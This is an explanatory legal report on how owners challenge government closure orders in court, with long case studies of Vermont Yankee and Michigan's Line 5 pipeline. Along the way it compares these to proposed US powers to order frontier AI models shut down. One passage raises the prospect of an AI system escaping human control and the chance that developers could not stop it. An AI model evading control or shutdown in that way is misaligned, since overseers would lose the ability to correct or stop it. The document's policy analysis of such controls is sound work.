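# Court challenges and federal preemption against government orders to close dangerous facilities

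## How an order to close a facility comes before a court

A closure order is a binding government instruction to stop operating a facility, product or system, temporarily or permanently. In the United States, the owner of a reactor, pipeline or mine can ask a judge to suspend, narrow or cancel a closure order, and so can a company that runs an AI model. An external shutdown authority is a body outside the AI developer with legal power to order that a model stop being run or offered. What can a court do to an order from such a body, and how fast?

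*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts an event similar to a closure order. On June 12, 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to take two models offline within hours. Congress is now considering more direct powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which has become law, that would let the government block dangerous models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the executive branch should have a temporary power of this sort, with judicial review and access to courts.

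A judge can suspend a closure order within days, and occasionally within hours. A ruling on whether the order was lawful commonly takes months or years, and much of the litigation is therefore about what happens to the facility in the meantime.

### Who issues closure orders and who can sue

State legislatures close facilities by statute, sometimes by making continued operation depend on their approval. Governors and state agencies use permits, emergency powers and the state's rights over its own land. Federal agencies act under particular statutes, such as the one that lets a mine inspector order people out of a mine. Courts also order closures, usually at the request of a government or an injured neighbor.

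Anyone who challenges an order in federal court needs standing, which is a personal stake in the outcome. According to *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), the plaintiff must have a concrete injury that is linked to the government's action and that a ruling would likely remedy. An owner ordered to shut down easily meets these requirements. A customer who loses a power supply, or the model its software runs on, may also have standing, though the link is weaker if the owner shut down more than the order required. A citizen who merely disapproves of the decision does not have standing.

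Governments also sue each other. *Arizona v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2012, began when the federal government sued Arizona over its immigration law. Sometimes the plaintiff is a person who wants the facility closed and thinks the responsible official is doing too little.

### From notice to final judgment

If a state regulator gives a chemical plant one week to shut down, the plant can keep running until the deadline. If the owner complies, the plant then goes idle. If the owner defies the order, the plant keeps running while penalties mount, and the regulator has to ask a judge to enforce the order. A well-advised owner will usually try to avoid both outcomes by going to court before the week ends.

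The owner starts the lawsuit by filing a complaint, which describes what the government did and why the owner considers it unlawful. Filing it doesn't stop the closure, so the owner asks at the same time for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps the regulator from enforcing the closure and lets the plant run past the deadline. A judge can grant one on written papers and, in an extreme case, before hearing from the other side. In federal court, an order granted without hearing from the other side expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

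The owner next asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that tells a party to do or stop doing something and lasts until the court decides the case. Both sides now submit evidence, and the judge weighs the owner's chances of winning against the harm that granting or denying the injunction would do in the meantime. This stage often takes weeks. If the judge grants the injunction, the owner can run the plant during the lawsuit. Otherwise the plant sits idle, and the owner may settle or give up well before judgment.

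The losing side can appeal that ruling at once, but the ruling stays in effect unless a court orders otherwise. A regulator who has lost therefore asks for a stay, which is a court's suspension of an order or judgment while a challenge or appeal is heard. If the appeals court stays the injunction, the closure order takes effect again and the plant has to stop; otherwise, the plant can run during the appeal. An owner who has lost can ask for an injunction pending appeal, which would block the closure order until the appeal is decided. A plant can therefore run, stop and run again within a few weeks, before any court has decided whether the closure order was lawful.

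At final judgment, the court either upholds the order and the plant closes, or finds the order unlawful and permanently blocks it, and the plant runs. Another appeal, with another request for a stay, can reverse the outcome. The result can also be mixed. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), a dispute over Vermont's nuclear plant, the appeals court upheld one permanent injunction against the state and threw out another, according to Justia's summary.

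Some statutes require the owner to exhaust the agency's own appeal process before suing. In an ordinary suit against a federal agency, federal courts cannot require this unless a statute or agency rule does. Other statutes send the challenge straight to an appeals court instead of a trial court, so the owner must ask the appeals court for a stay.

### Orders that bind at once and orders that need a judge

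The order against the chemical plant was self-executing, meaning it bound the owner from the deadline without a judge's approval. Many closure powers do not work this way. Two federal safety laws illustrate the difference well because the Secretary of Labor administers both.

Under the section of the federal Mine Act that GovInfo publishes as *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine determines how far it extends and orders the operator to get people out of that area, with limited exceptions. No judge takes part in this decision. The operator then has 30 days to seek review by a commission, which must hold a hearing quickly and can change or cancel the order. But according to PolicyRisk's summary of *Title 30, §817*, neither the commission nor the courts may give temporary relief from an imminent-danger order, so the operator cannot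 get the restraining order or preliminary injunction that the owner of the chemical plant hoped for.

To stop an imminent danger in a factory, the Secretary of Labor has to go to court. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which OSHA publishes as *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, lets a federal district court restrain a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The court can issue such an order only on the Secretary's petition, and an inspector who finds the danger can only recommend that the Secretary seek one. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek relief, the subsection that FindLaw reproduces under *Injunction proceedings* lets workers at risk ask a court for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling an official to act.

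This difference determines who is harmed by delay. If a judge hesitates or has a full calendar, matters stay as they are. The mine operator loses production while the tunnel sits empty, and so has every reason to hurry. At the factory, people go on working beside the hazard while the employer earns as usual and can tolerate a slow case.

Neither harm is easy to undo. The general law that allows suits against federal agencies does not authorize money damages, so an owner who defeats a federal order after two years cannot recover the lost income in that suit and needs another legal basis to claim it. A worker injured by the hazard during the wait is even worse off. Choosing between the two designs means judging whether it does more harm to close a safe facility or to leave a dangerous one open.

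Recent AI proposals in Congress mostly put the burden on the developer. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House on July 23 as H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to shut down a system after determining that a serious incident, such as a loss of control, had occurred. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and asking would not suspend the order. Under the July version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order against a model could rest on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. At the usual pace of litigation, an order that short could expire before an appeals court ruled on a preliminary injunction.

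An order may not stop a facility's operations right away, even if it is legally binding immediately, because the officials who issue it cannot shut the system down themselves. A supporter of Lieu's bill, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, points out that no law now guarantees that the leading developers could shut down a system that escaped human control. A developer might also refuse. Lieu's bill would penalize refusal by up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would let the Attorney General sue. A year of refusal at the maximum rate would cost $7.3 billion. That would ruin a company near the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, but a much larger one might be able to pay it. The government would probably still end up asking a judge for an injunction against such a company, since anyone who disobeys a court order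 risks punishment for contempt.

### State orders and federal orders

The legal argument depends heavily on whether a state or the federal government gave the order. Challengers to a state order argue mainly that it is preempted, meaning that federal law displaces it. Challengers to a federal order argue that the agency lacked the power to issue it, gave the owner no hearing or failed to justify its decision.

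Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" over any contrary state law. A judge who finds a state safety order preempted does not have to decide whether the facility is safe. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes three forms of preemption, including express and field preemption. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute states that it displaces state law. For example, a state cannot set airline fares because Congress has barred state laws related to airline prices. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is such a field, so a state cannot shut a reactor over fears of a radiation leak.

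Conflict preemption covers state and federal laws that cannot work together. Sometimes nobody could obey both, as when a state requires a drug maker to strengthen a warning label that federal law forbids it to change. The Supreme Court has read impossibility broadly, finding it even where the company could have asked federal regulators for permission or stopped selling the product. In other cases, called obstacle preemption, a company could obey both laws, but the state law interferes with what Congress wanted, such as a single national standard. Obstacle preemption looks like the more natural argument against a closure order, because a federal license normally permits an owner to operate but does not require it. An owner who shuts down on a state's instruction therefore usually breaks no federal law.

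Courts sometimes favor states in preemption disputes by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional power to protect health and safety unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". But the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and Adkins and colleagues point to several cases that found preemption without mentioning it. Even where Congress has not legislated, a state order may violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limit on state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade. A state that closed only the plants of out-of-state companies would be open to this challenge.

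An owner challenging a federal agency's order relies mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which provides for judicial review, a court's examination of whether a government action is lawful and adequately reasoned. A court might set aside an order closing a plant, for example, because the agency ignored inspection results that the owner had submitted. The APA has gaps that matter in emergencies. It covers only final agency action, and some courts have declined to review press releases and negotiating positions, so a company that switches off a model after a worried call from an official may have nothing to challenge. The President is not an "agency" under the act, so an owner challenging a presidential order has to rely on the Constitution or argue that the President exceeded his legal powers.

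Due process is the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to respond when the government takes away liberty or property. An agency would ordinarily violate this right if it revoked an operating license without telling the holder what the holder had done wrong. The right also binds the states, so a challenge to a state order can rely on it.

An owner who wins an APA case usually asks for vacatur, the court's cancellation of the government action. If a court vacates a closure order, the order has no legal effect and the owner may reopen. An injunction instead forbids officials to enforce the order. Vacatur is also easier to get, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). The owner has to prove only that the action was unlawful, while for a permanent injunction the owner must also show that no other remedy,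 including money, could cure the harm and that the injunction serves the public interest. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, which has cast doubt on vacatur where a regulation affects millions. That doubt matters less for an order addressed to a single owner who is already in court.

An owner who wins in court may still be unable to reopen the facility, because courts sometimes send a defective order back to the agency to fix and leave it in force in the meantime. The agency may also withdraw its order before the court rules, and the court may then dismiss the case as moot because no live dispute remains. Courts are wary of defendants who change course only to avoid a ruling, but some federal appeals courts trust a government agency's change of course more readily than a private party's. If the case is dismissed, the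 owner can reopen after, say, a month's closure without learning whether the order was lawful.

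## Why Vermont could not close the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant

Vermont's legislature passed laws that would have closed the state's only nuclear plant in March 2012 unless legislators voted to keep it open. They never did, but the plant ran for almost three more years because federal judges concluded that the legislators had acted out of fear about radiation safety, which Congress has reserved to the federal government. States may still reject nuclear power for other reasons, such as cost, so the outcome depended largely on the legislators' motives.

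### The line between safety and economics

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under federal licenses, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. In its 2013 ruling on Vermont's appeal, *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit said Congress believed that federal regulators were better qualified than the states to set safety standards in such a complex field. But the act does not require any state to accept a reactor, and two of its clauses preserve state powers. One covers the generation, sale and transmission of electricity from licensed plants. The other protects state authority to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", which suggests that a state's purpose in regulating matters.

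The Supreme Court drew the line between federal and state power over nuclear plants in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) (*Pacific Gas*). California had barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that there was a workable long-term way to dispose of spent fuel, the highly radioactive used fuel from reactors. Without one, stored fuel might leak and harm people. Storage space might also run out, which would force a reactor to shut down and leave the utility and its customers paying for a plant that produced nothing.

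The Court held that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, so a state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" is invalid. States keep their traditional authority over whether they need more power, what kinds of plants to license, how to use land and what customers pay. California's moratorium survived because a legislative committee had justified it on purely economic grounds, reasoning that without a disposal method, used fuel would pile up and lead to unpredictable costs or shutdowns. The law required only that a disposal method exist and set no standard for its safety.

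The justices made little effort to find out whether California's legislators had other reasons. The Court remarked that inquiring into legislative motive is "often an unsatisfactory venture", because one legislator's reason for supporting a bill may not be another's. A state's reasons could therefore decide later cases, but judges had little guidance on how hard to look for them.

### How Vermont made the plant's future depend on a vote

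Vermont Yankee opened in 1972 with a 40-year federal license due to expire on March 21, 2012. Entergy, a New Orleans company, bid for the plant in 2001. To run it, Entergy also needed a certificate of public good, a state license from the Vermont Public Service Board, which regulates utilities. In a 2002 agreement with the state, Entergy promised Vermont's utilities favorable prices until 2012 and waived any claim that federal law preempted the Board's jurisdiction. Entergy later said it had accepted the prices because it feared state officials would otherwise not recommend the certificate. The Board approved the sale on June 13, 2002.

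The first disputed law grew out of a plan to raise the plant's output by 20 percent, which would also produce more spent fuel. Entergy wanted to store the fuel on the site in sealed metal casks, and the NRC had approved the design. But a 1977 Vermont law required the legislature to approve new nuclear waste storage. A 1979 exemption named the plant's previous owner, and the state attorney general's office concluded that it did not cover Entergy.

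Act 74, which took effect on June 21, 2005, let the Board approve the storage, but only for fuel from operations up to March 21, 2012. The legislature would have to approve storage of any later fuel. Without that approval, the plant would have nowhere to put its fuel and would have to close. The act also incorporated an agreement in which Entergy accepted rules on how to space the casks and monitor their temperature and radiation.

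Act 74 had given the legislature control only over storage at Vermont Yankee, but Act 160 also let it decide whether the plant could keep operating. Entergy applied to the NRC on January 25, 2006, for permission to run the plant until 2032. One week later, legislators began work on the bill, which required their explicit approval for any nuclear plant to operate in Vermont, and they passed it on May 18. The Board could no longer issue a new certificate for Vermont Yankee unless the legislature had first approved continued operation.

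To inform that vote, Act 189 of June 5, 2008, ordered inspections of the plant's electrical, emergency and mechanical systems and created a panel of nuclear experts to oversee them. Legislators called this a reliability assessment.

On January 7, 2010, Entergy disclosed that the plant was leaking tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The Senate was already considering a bill to allow 20 more years of operation, and rejected it 26 to 4 on February 24. The NRC concluded that the leak had not harmed public health, and a consultant for Vermont later found that it had not made the plant less reliable. On March 21, 2011, the NRC renewed the plant's license for 20 years, until 2032, but Entergy's state permission to run the plant still ended in March 2012.

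### The refused injunction and the trial

Entergy sued Vermont's governor, attorney general and Board members on April 18, 2011, and asked for a preliminary injunction. It argued that it had to decide within days whether to buy about $60 million of fuel, and that buying it made little sense if the state was going to close the plant. Judge J. Garvan Murtha denied the injunction on July 18. He thought a short injunction would not cure the harm Entergy described, because the doubt about the plant's future would last until he decided the case. Entergy bought the fuel without the injunction.

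The refusal hurt Entergy less than it would have hurt an owner already ordered to stop, because Vermont's deadline was still eight months away. Murtha held a three-day trial in September and hurried his decision to issue it before the license date, according to *A win for Vermont Yankee*, an account from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. On January 19, 2012, he ruled for Entergy and permanently barred Vermont from closing the plant under Act 160 or the part of Act 74 that required a vote on storage.

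In a passage quoted in Eurasia Review's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Plant Wins Right To Keep Generating*, Murtha left Vermont able to refuse a new certificate on any ground that federal law allowed, so the plant had no guaranteed right to run until 2032. Soon after the ruling, on February 22, Vermont suggested that it still had authority over the plant's spent fuel under another clause of Act 74, which limited the Board's storage permission to fuel produced before the deadline. Murtha blocked the use of that clause on March 19, two days before the plant would have had to stop.

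### How the judges found a safety motive

Vermont appealed, and the Second Circuit ruled on August 14, 2013. The state defended Act 74 and Act 160 as ways to encourage renewable energy and find cheaper power, which are economic aims that *Pacific Gas* allows. Neither act gave fear of radiation as its purpose, and the state asked the judges to accept any reasonable economic justification. They refused because a legislature could then escape almost any federal law by publishing a report that named some other purpose.

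The judges first asked whether closing the plant would serve Vermont's stated aims. In California in the 1970s, a local utility typically made its own power and sold it to customers who had no other supplier, so those customers bore the cost of a badly planned reactor. Vermont Yankee was a merchant generator, a plant that sells power on an open regional market. If its power became too expensive, Vermont's utilities could buy elsewhere. They could also buy renewable power from other states while the plant kept running, and the Board had recently let them buy from the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire.

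The Board's earlier findings also hurt the state's case. In 2002 the Board found that renewable sources could not quickly replace Vermont Yankee and that utilities would have to rely largely on fossil fuels. Four years later it warned that losing the plant would probably raise the cost of power. Vermont's better economic argument was that Entergy might go bankrupt and leave taxpayers to pay for dismantling the plant. The judges gave this argument little weight because the NRC requires owners to set aside money for that purpose.

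The court found these explanations implausible and turned to what legislators and officials had said while working on the bills. Vermont's part-time legislature publishes no formal committee reports, so Murtha listened to many hours of audio recordings. On one, the chair of the Senate Finance Committee learned that federal law bars the state from regulating radiological safety and replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety". Another committee member worried that the courts would overturn a law based on safety, and added, "That's all it's going to be based on".

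The recordings also captured officials coaching legislators. One official advised a representative working on Act 74 to call his question about the value of keeping the plant an "aesthetic issue". During the hearings on Act 189, a state official handed out a sheet titled "Everything You Wanted to Ask About Preemption But Shouldn't". Legislators welcomed the idea of putting the rules on storage casks into the agreement with Entergy, where they seemed less vulnerable to a preemption challenge. The waiver Entergy had signed also counted against the state because it suggested that officials doubted their laws would survive in court.

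This evidence is limited because Vermont's legislature has 180 members, many of the most damaging remarks came from committee hearings, and the House did not usually record its floor debates. Some legislators probably cared mainly about electricity prices. The court accepted that members had mixed motives and required Entergy to prove that radiological safety was the primary purpose. It concluded that the record would satisfy "any conceivable standard". The court therefore did not decide how much concern about safety would invalidate a law, as it would have had to do if the legislators had been less candid.

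### Why closure by inaction troubled the court

Before Act 160, the Board would have decided whether to renew the certificate. Entergy could have appealed a refusal to the Vermont Supreme Court and argued that the Board had relied on a preempted reason. Under Act 160, the legislature could close the plant by doing nothing. It did not have to vote or give a reason, and no court could review its failure to pass a bill.

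Entergy had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as written, without waiting to see how officials apply it. Courts are usually reluctant to do this because officials may never misuse the law. The judges examined the motive behind the law itself, however, because a later case would probably never arise. If the legislature let the deadline pass, the plant would close and Entergy would have no decision to appeal.

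They did not hold that a legislature may never take a licensing decision away from an agency. Murtha had also declined to tell Vermont how to divide power among the branches of its government. The transfer looked suspicious because of what legislators had said about safety, and because it removed the review that might have exposed a forbidden reason. A state's closure decision is more likely to survive a court challenge if it is left to an agency that holds hearings and explains its decisions, even though the owner could then appeal.

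### The full ruling and Judge Carney's doubts

The appeals court held that the Atomic Energy Act preempts all of Act 160 and the two storage clauses of Act 74, and it upheld the injunctions against enforcing them. Entergy had shown that closure would cause irreparable harm, partly because the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from most damages suits in federal court, prevented it from recovering its losses from Vermont. The dispute over Act 189 was moot because Entergy had already completed the safety studies.

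Vermont won its appeal on the issue of electricity prices. Murtha had found that the state meant to let the plant continue only if Entergy sold power to Vermont's utilities below market rates, and had held that this violated the dormant Commerce Clause. The appeals court reversed because the two sides had not signed any such contract. Without a contract's terms, the judges could not tell whether it would affect customers in other states, so the claim was unripe, meaning Entergy had brought it too early. They added that a contract reserving part of the plant's output for Vermont would probably be unlawful.

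Entergy also claimed that a forced discount would violate the Federal Power Act, which puts wholesale electricity prices under federal control. Both courts found this claim unripe too. If Vermont obtained such a contract, Entergy should first take it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agency that oversees those prices.

Judge Susan Carney agreed that the state had to lose, but only because *Pacific Gas* bound her. In her concurrence, Carney (2013) distinguished setting a safety standard, such as telling a plant which backup generator to install, from deciding not to keep a plant after its state license expires. She had no doubt that Congress meant to prevent states from doing the first, but she thought the second imposed no safety standard at all. She placed Vermont's laws, apart from the cask rules, in the second group.

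The NRC had seemed to accept that states could make such decisions. In a 2007 report on Vermont Yankee, it wrote that state regulators and the owners would "ultimately decide" whether the plant kept running after a federal license renewal, based on matters such as the need for power. Carney noted that neither side had cited a case in which the Supreme Court used the Atomic Energy Act to strike down a state statute. She thought it "impossible to divorce safety concerns" from a legislature's choice about nuclear power, and feared that the ruling would merely lead states to hide those concerns.

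### The plant closes anyway

On August 27, 2013, thirteen days after winning the appeal, Entergy announced that it would close Vermont Yankee. Cheap natural gas had pushed down the wholesale price of electricity, and a plant with a single reactor was expensive to run. Entergy also blamed the design of the regional electricity market, which it said kept prices artificially low. It settled its remaining disputes with Vermont in December 2013, and the reactor shut down permanently on December 29, 2014.

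The court victory let Entergy run the plant for about 33 months past Vermont's deadline, far less than the 20 years the NRC had allowed. Selling power on the open market had helped Entergy in court by undermining Vermont's argument about costs, but it also meant that the company earned less when prices fell.

### Two later tests of the rule

The Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company that wanted to mine a large deposit there sued. Federal law leaves mining on private land to the states, but the NRC regulates processing the ore and storing the radioactive waste. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared those later steps, so the ban was a disguised safety rule.

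Six justices upheld the ban, but they split evenly on why. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing the lead opinion for three of them, found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act that took the regulation of mining away from the states. He also distrusted the search for lawmakers' hidden motives. He warned that judges might have to let litigants question state officials about their private reasons, that legislators would debate less openly, and that the same ban could be valid in one state and void in the next because of what a few people had said about it. He read *Pacific Gas* as a case about building nuclear plants and refused to extend its inquiry into purpose to mining.

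Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three justices, agreed that mining fell outside the federal field but thought Gorsuch's discussion of motive went well beyond what the case required. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others dissented, arguing that a state may not use its power over mining to control radiation hazards at the later stages that the NRC regulates.

The Vermont ruling survives this decision, since only three justices objected to examining legislators' motives and the Court did not overrule *Pacific Gas*. Vermont's laws also came closer to the core of federal authority than Virginia's did, because they would have stopped a reactor that held a valid NRC license. But Gorsuch's objections have some force in the Vermont case. Much of the evidence there came from legislators talking fairly openly in committee, and a more guarded legislature might have been able to keep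 the same law.

New York soon tried something similar. Holtec, a company that dismantles nuclear plants, planned to release treated water containing tritium into the Hudson River from Indian Point, a closed plant it owns. In February 2023 a state senator, Peter Harckham, introduced a bill titled "Prohibition against radiological pollution" and justified it partly by the risk to health and drinking water. In May, Harckham and a colleague introduced a new version, which they justified by house prices and local economic development (Karas, 2025, *Holtec International v. State of New York*). The governor signed it in August. The new law banned releases of radioactive material into the Hudson from plants being dismantled, except where federal law preempted the ban.

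The change looks like an attempt to stay within what *Pacific Gas* allows. Holtec sued in April 2024, and Judge Kenneth Karas ruled for the company on September 24, 2025. According to Kennedy (2025), in *Very Bad News about Save the Hudson Law*, Karas found that the ban prevented Holtec from using a disposal method that federal regulators allow, and that it directly and substantially affected decisions about radiological safety. This reasoning follows *English v. General Electric* (1990), in which the Supreme Court said that a state law can enter the federal field by affecting the safety decisions of those who build or run nuclear facilities.

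*New York Gov. Hochul*, a press report reposted by TMIA, says Karas found that the law was not meant to protect the public from radiation. If so, New York's lawyers overcame the problem that had defeated Vermont, but the state still lost. The estimated radiation exposure from the plant's releases was small, about one-thousandth of the federal limit of 25 millirem. That did not help New York, which could not set a stricter limit of its own.

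New York appealed in October 2025 (Goldberg, 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). The case is before the same appeals court that ruled against Vermont. Oral argument was still to come on June 23, 2026 (Engineering News-Record, *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

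Holtec has had less success in Massachusetts, where it wants to release wastewater from the closed Pilgrim plant into Cape Cod Bay. State officials refused permission in 2024 under a law that protects the bay as an ocean sanctuary. The company lost an appeal in September 2026, according to *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water* (Barnes, 2026). A law that restricts industrial waste in general is probably easier to defend than one written for a nuclear plant, because it is harder to describe as a radiation rule.

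### Should a closure stand or fall by its motive?

Judges have good reason to consider a state's motive. Congress protected state regulation "for purposes other than" guarding against radiation, and a court cannot apply those words without asking what the state's purpose was. If courts ignored motive, Vermont could have closed the whole plant out of fear of a leak, even though it could not have ordered Entergy to strengthen a single cask for the same reason. That would be strange, since closure is the most drastic safety measure available.

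The test also protects the federal system for judging nuclear safety. The Second Circuit pointed out that Vermont and its residents could use that system by asking the NRC for a hearing on a license and challenging the result in a federal appeals court. The NRC had studied Vermont Yankee and decided that it could run safely for 20 more years. Without the test, a state could override such a decision just by calling its objection economic.

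The first objection to the test is that it rewards legislators for hiding their reasons. Two states could pass identical laws for identical reasons, and the one whose legislators spoke honestly would lose. Vermont's legislators knew this and tried to hide their safety concerns, but did it badly. The next state can hire better lawyers, as New York seems to have done. Judges then have to search recordings for slips of the tongue, and the public learns less about why its representatives want a plant closed.

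Legislators' safety motives are also hard to separate from their economic ones. A serious accident in Vermont would have hurt tourism and farming as well as people's health, so a legislator who worried about the state's economy also had reason to worry about a leak. Most people would also expect a legislature to consider danger before agreeing to host a reactor for another 20 years, but under the test it may consider almost anything except danger.

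Judges could instead ask only what a state law does. New York's ban would probably still fail, because it told Holtec how to handle radioactive water. Vermont might have won, because its laws, apart from the cask rules, did not tell Entergy how to run the plant safely. Carney thought a state should be free to refuse a plant another term when its license expires. But a state could then use the end of a license to reject the NRC's judgment on safety while leaving every federal rule formally intact. Carney and the majority disagreed mainly about whether that is a fair use of state power or a way around federal law.

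Carney's view fits the text of the act better where a state license has expired, since Congress never required states to host reactors. It gives much less support to a state that orders a plant to stop operating partway through its license because of a new fear about radiation. Such an order would openly contradict the NRC's judgment that the plant was safe to run and would probably fail under either test.

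The Vermont ruling has less force in other industries. According to a legal commentary published by JD Supra soon after the decision, the ruling's impact was probably limited to nuclear power because it rests on *Pacific Gas*. A motive test like this one matters only where Congress has reserved safety to the federal government but left states other grounds for closing a facility. Congress has expressly barred state safety standards for interstate pipelines, and it has not reserved AI safety to the federal government.

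## How Michigan's order to shut the Line 5 pipeline was held up for years

On November 13, 2020, Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, gave the Canadian energy company Enbridge 180 days to stop running its Line 5 pipeline under the Straits of Mackinac, the channel between Lake Michigan and Lake Huron. The pipeline still carries oil six years later. A federal judge blocked her order in December 2025 because Congress has reserved the safety of interstate pipelines to the federal government. By then the two sides had spent five years in court, much of it arguing about which court should hear the dispute.

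### The notice and the 1953 easement

Line 5 carries up to 540,000 barrels of crude oil and natural gas liquids a day from Superior, Wisconsin, to Sarnia, Ontario. Four of its 645 miles cross the Straits of Mackinac as a pair of 20-inch pipes. Michigan owns the lakebed there, and in 1953 it granted Enbridge's predecessor an easement, or right to use the land. According to Judge Robert Jonker's *Opinion and Order* (2025), the easement had no end date but set detailed conditions for building and running the pipes. Michigan could terminate it if the company broke a condition and failed to correct the breach within 90 days of a written warning.

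In 2018 a tugboat dragged an anchor across the Straits and dented Line 5 in at least three places, without rupturing it. In June 2020 the state learned that anchors, cables or similar objects had struck both pipes, damaging their coating and one of the supports. People in Michigan already had reason to doubt Enbridge. In 2017 its engineers revealed that they had known for three years about gaps in the coating, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court rules for Michigan* (2026).

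Whitmer and Dan Eichinger, the director of the state's Department of Natural Resources, revoked the easement partly on the basis of the public trust doctrine. Under that doctrine, a state holds navigable waters and the land beneath them for public uses such as fishing and boating, and may not give that land away to the public's detriment. The officials argued that the easement had been void since 1953 because Michigan never made the formal finding that the doctrine requires. They also argued that, regardless of what the state had found in 1953, pumping oil through old pipes under a busy shipping lane now posed an unreasonable threat to the lakes.

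Their other ground was that Enbridge had broken the easement's terms by failing to use the "due care of a reasonably prudent person". They said it had left stretches of pipe longer than 75 feet unsupported, let the coating deteriorate and bent the pipes more sharply than the easement allowed.

The 180 days ran out on May 12, 2021, and Enbridge kept the pipeline running. Whitmer had sued on the day of the notice for an injunction to enforce it, but she dropped the suit a year later without having won the injunction. Delay therefore favored Enbridge, which kept earning money during the litigation, just as delay favors a factory owner when a regulator has to ask a judge to order a hazard removed.

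Michigan judge James Jamo had acted faster in an earlier lawsuit by the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel. In June 2020, he issued a restraining order that shut the pipeline. Enbridge restarted it after meeting safety requirements.

### Three lawsuits in two court systems

Nessel had sued in state court in 2019. She asked for a declaration that the easement was void and argued that the pipeline was a public nuisance and violated Michigan's environmental law. Whitmer sued to enforce the notice in 2020, also in state court. That same month Enbridge filed *Enbridge v. Whitmer*, asking a federal court to block the notice.

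Michigan wanted the case heard in state court, where judges regularly apply the public trust doctrine, but Enbridge wanted it in federal court. When a state sues a company in state court, the company can move the case to federal court if it depends on a substantial question of federal law. This is called removal, and the company normally has 30 days to do it.

| Date | Step | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
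| June 27, 2019 | Nessel sues in state court | Nothing yet; Enbridge stays in state court and argues there that federal law preempts her claims |
| November 13, 2020 | Whitmer issues the notice and sues to enforce it | Nothing yet; Enbridge removes her suit and files its own |
| November 16, 2021 | A federal court refuses to send Whitmer's suit back | Her claims raise federal questions under two statutes and a treaty; she soon drops the suit |
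| December 15, 2021 | Enbridge removes Nessel's suit, 887 days after receiving it | The federal court later excuses the delay |
| June 2024 | The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, rules on that removal | Enbridge acted too late, so Nessel's suit returns to state court |
| April 23, 2025 | The Sixth Circuit rules on immunity | Enbridge may sue the state officials in federal court |
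| December 17, 2025 | Jonker rules in Enbridge's suit | Federal law preempts the notice, and the officials may not enforce it |
| April 22, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules on the removal of Nessel's suit | Her suit belongs in state court; the justices do not consider whether Line 5 should close |

The removal fight began when Whitmer lost her bid to return to state court and dropped her case. That left Nessel's suit, which the parties had agreed to put on hold, as Michigan's way back to a state judge. Enbridge removed that suit to federal court 15 days after Whitmer dropped hers. The district court allowed the removal because it thought Michigan was using court procedure to gain an unfair advantage.

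The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ending an argument over the 30-day deadline that had lasted more than four years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that judges have no power to extend the deadline for reasons of fairness. Congress had listed detailed exceptions, such as a fresh 30 days for a defendant when a later document first reveals that the case is removable, and an extension "for cause shown" for a foreign state. These would serve no purpose if judges could make their own. Sotomayor also wrote that Congress wanted the parties to settle the choice of court early, so that they did not waste years in one court before moving to another.

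Michigan also caused some of the delay. More than a year and a half after Enbridge sued, the state asked the court to dismiss the case, claiming immunity under the Eleventh Amendment. An exception to that immunity lets a company sue state officials to stop them from violating federal law. Michigan argued that the exception should not apply because Enbridge was in effect seeking control of state land. A state that loses on immunity can appeal immediately, and the Sixth Circuit did not reject the defense until its April 2025 ruling in *Enbridge Energy v. Whitmer*. Michigan then asked the Supreme Court to take up the question, and Enbridge opposed the petition in February 2026, according to Mealey's *Companies Ask High Court To Deny Petition In 2nd Michigan Pipeline Case* (2026).

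The state also asked Jonker to abstain and leave the dispute to the state court that had Nessel's case. Federal judges sometimes abstain to avoid interfering with or duplicating a state proceeding, but they have a strong duty to decide cases properly before them. Under Sixth Circuit precedent, a judge need not abstain when a preemption claim is "facially conclusive", meaning the judge can decide it without interpreting state law or resolving disputed facts. Jonker found that Enbridge's claims met this test. He also refused to pause the case, which by then had been pending for five years.

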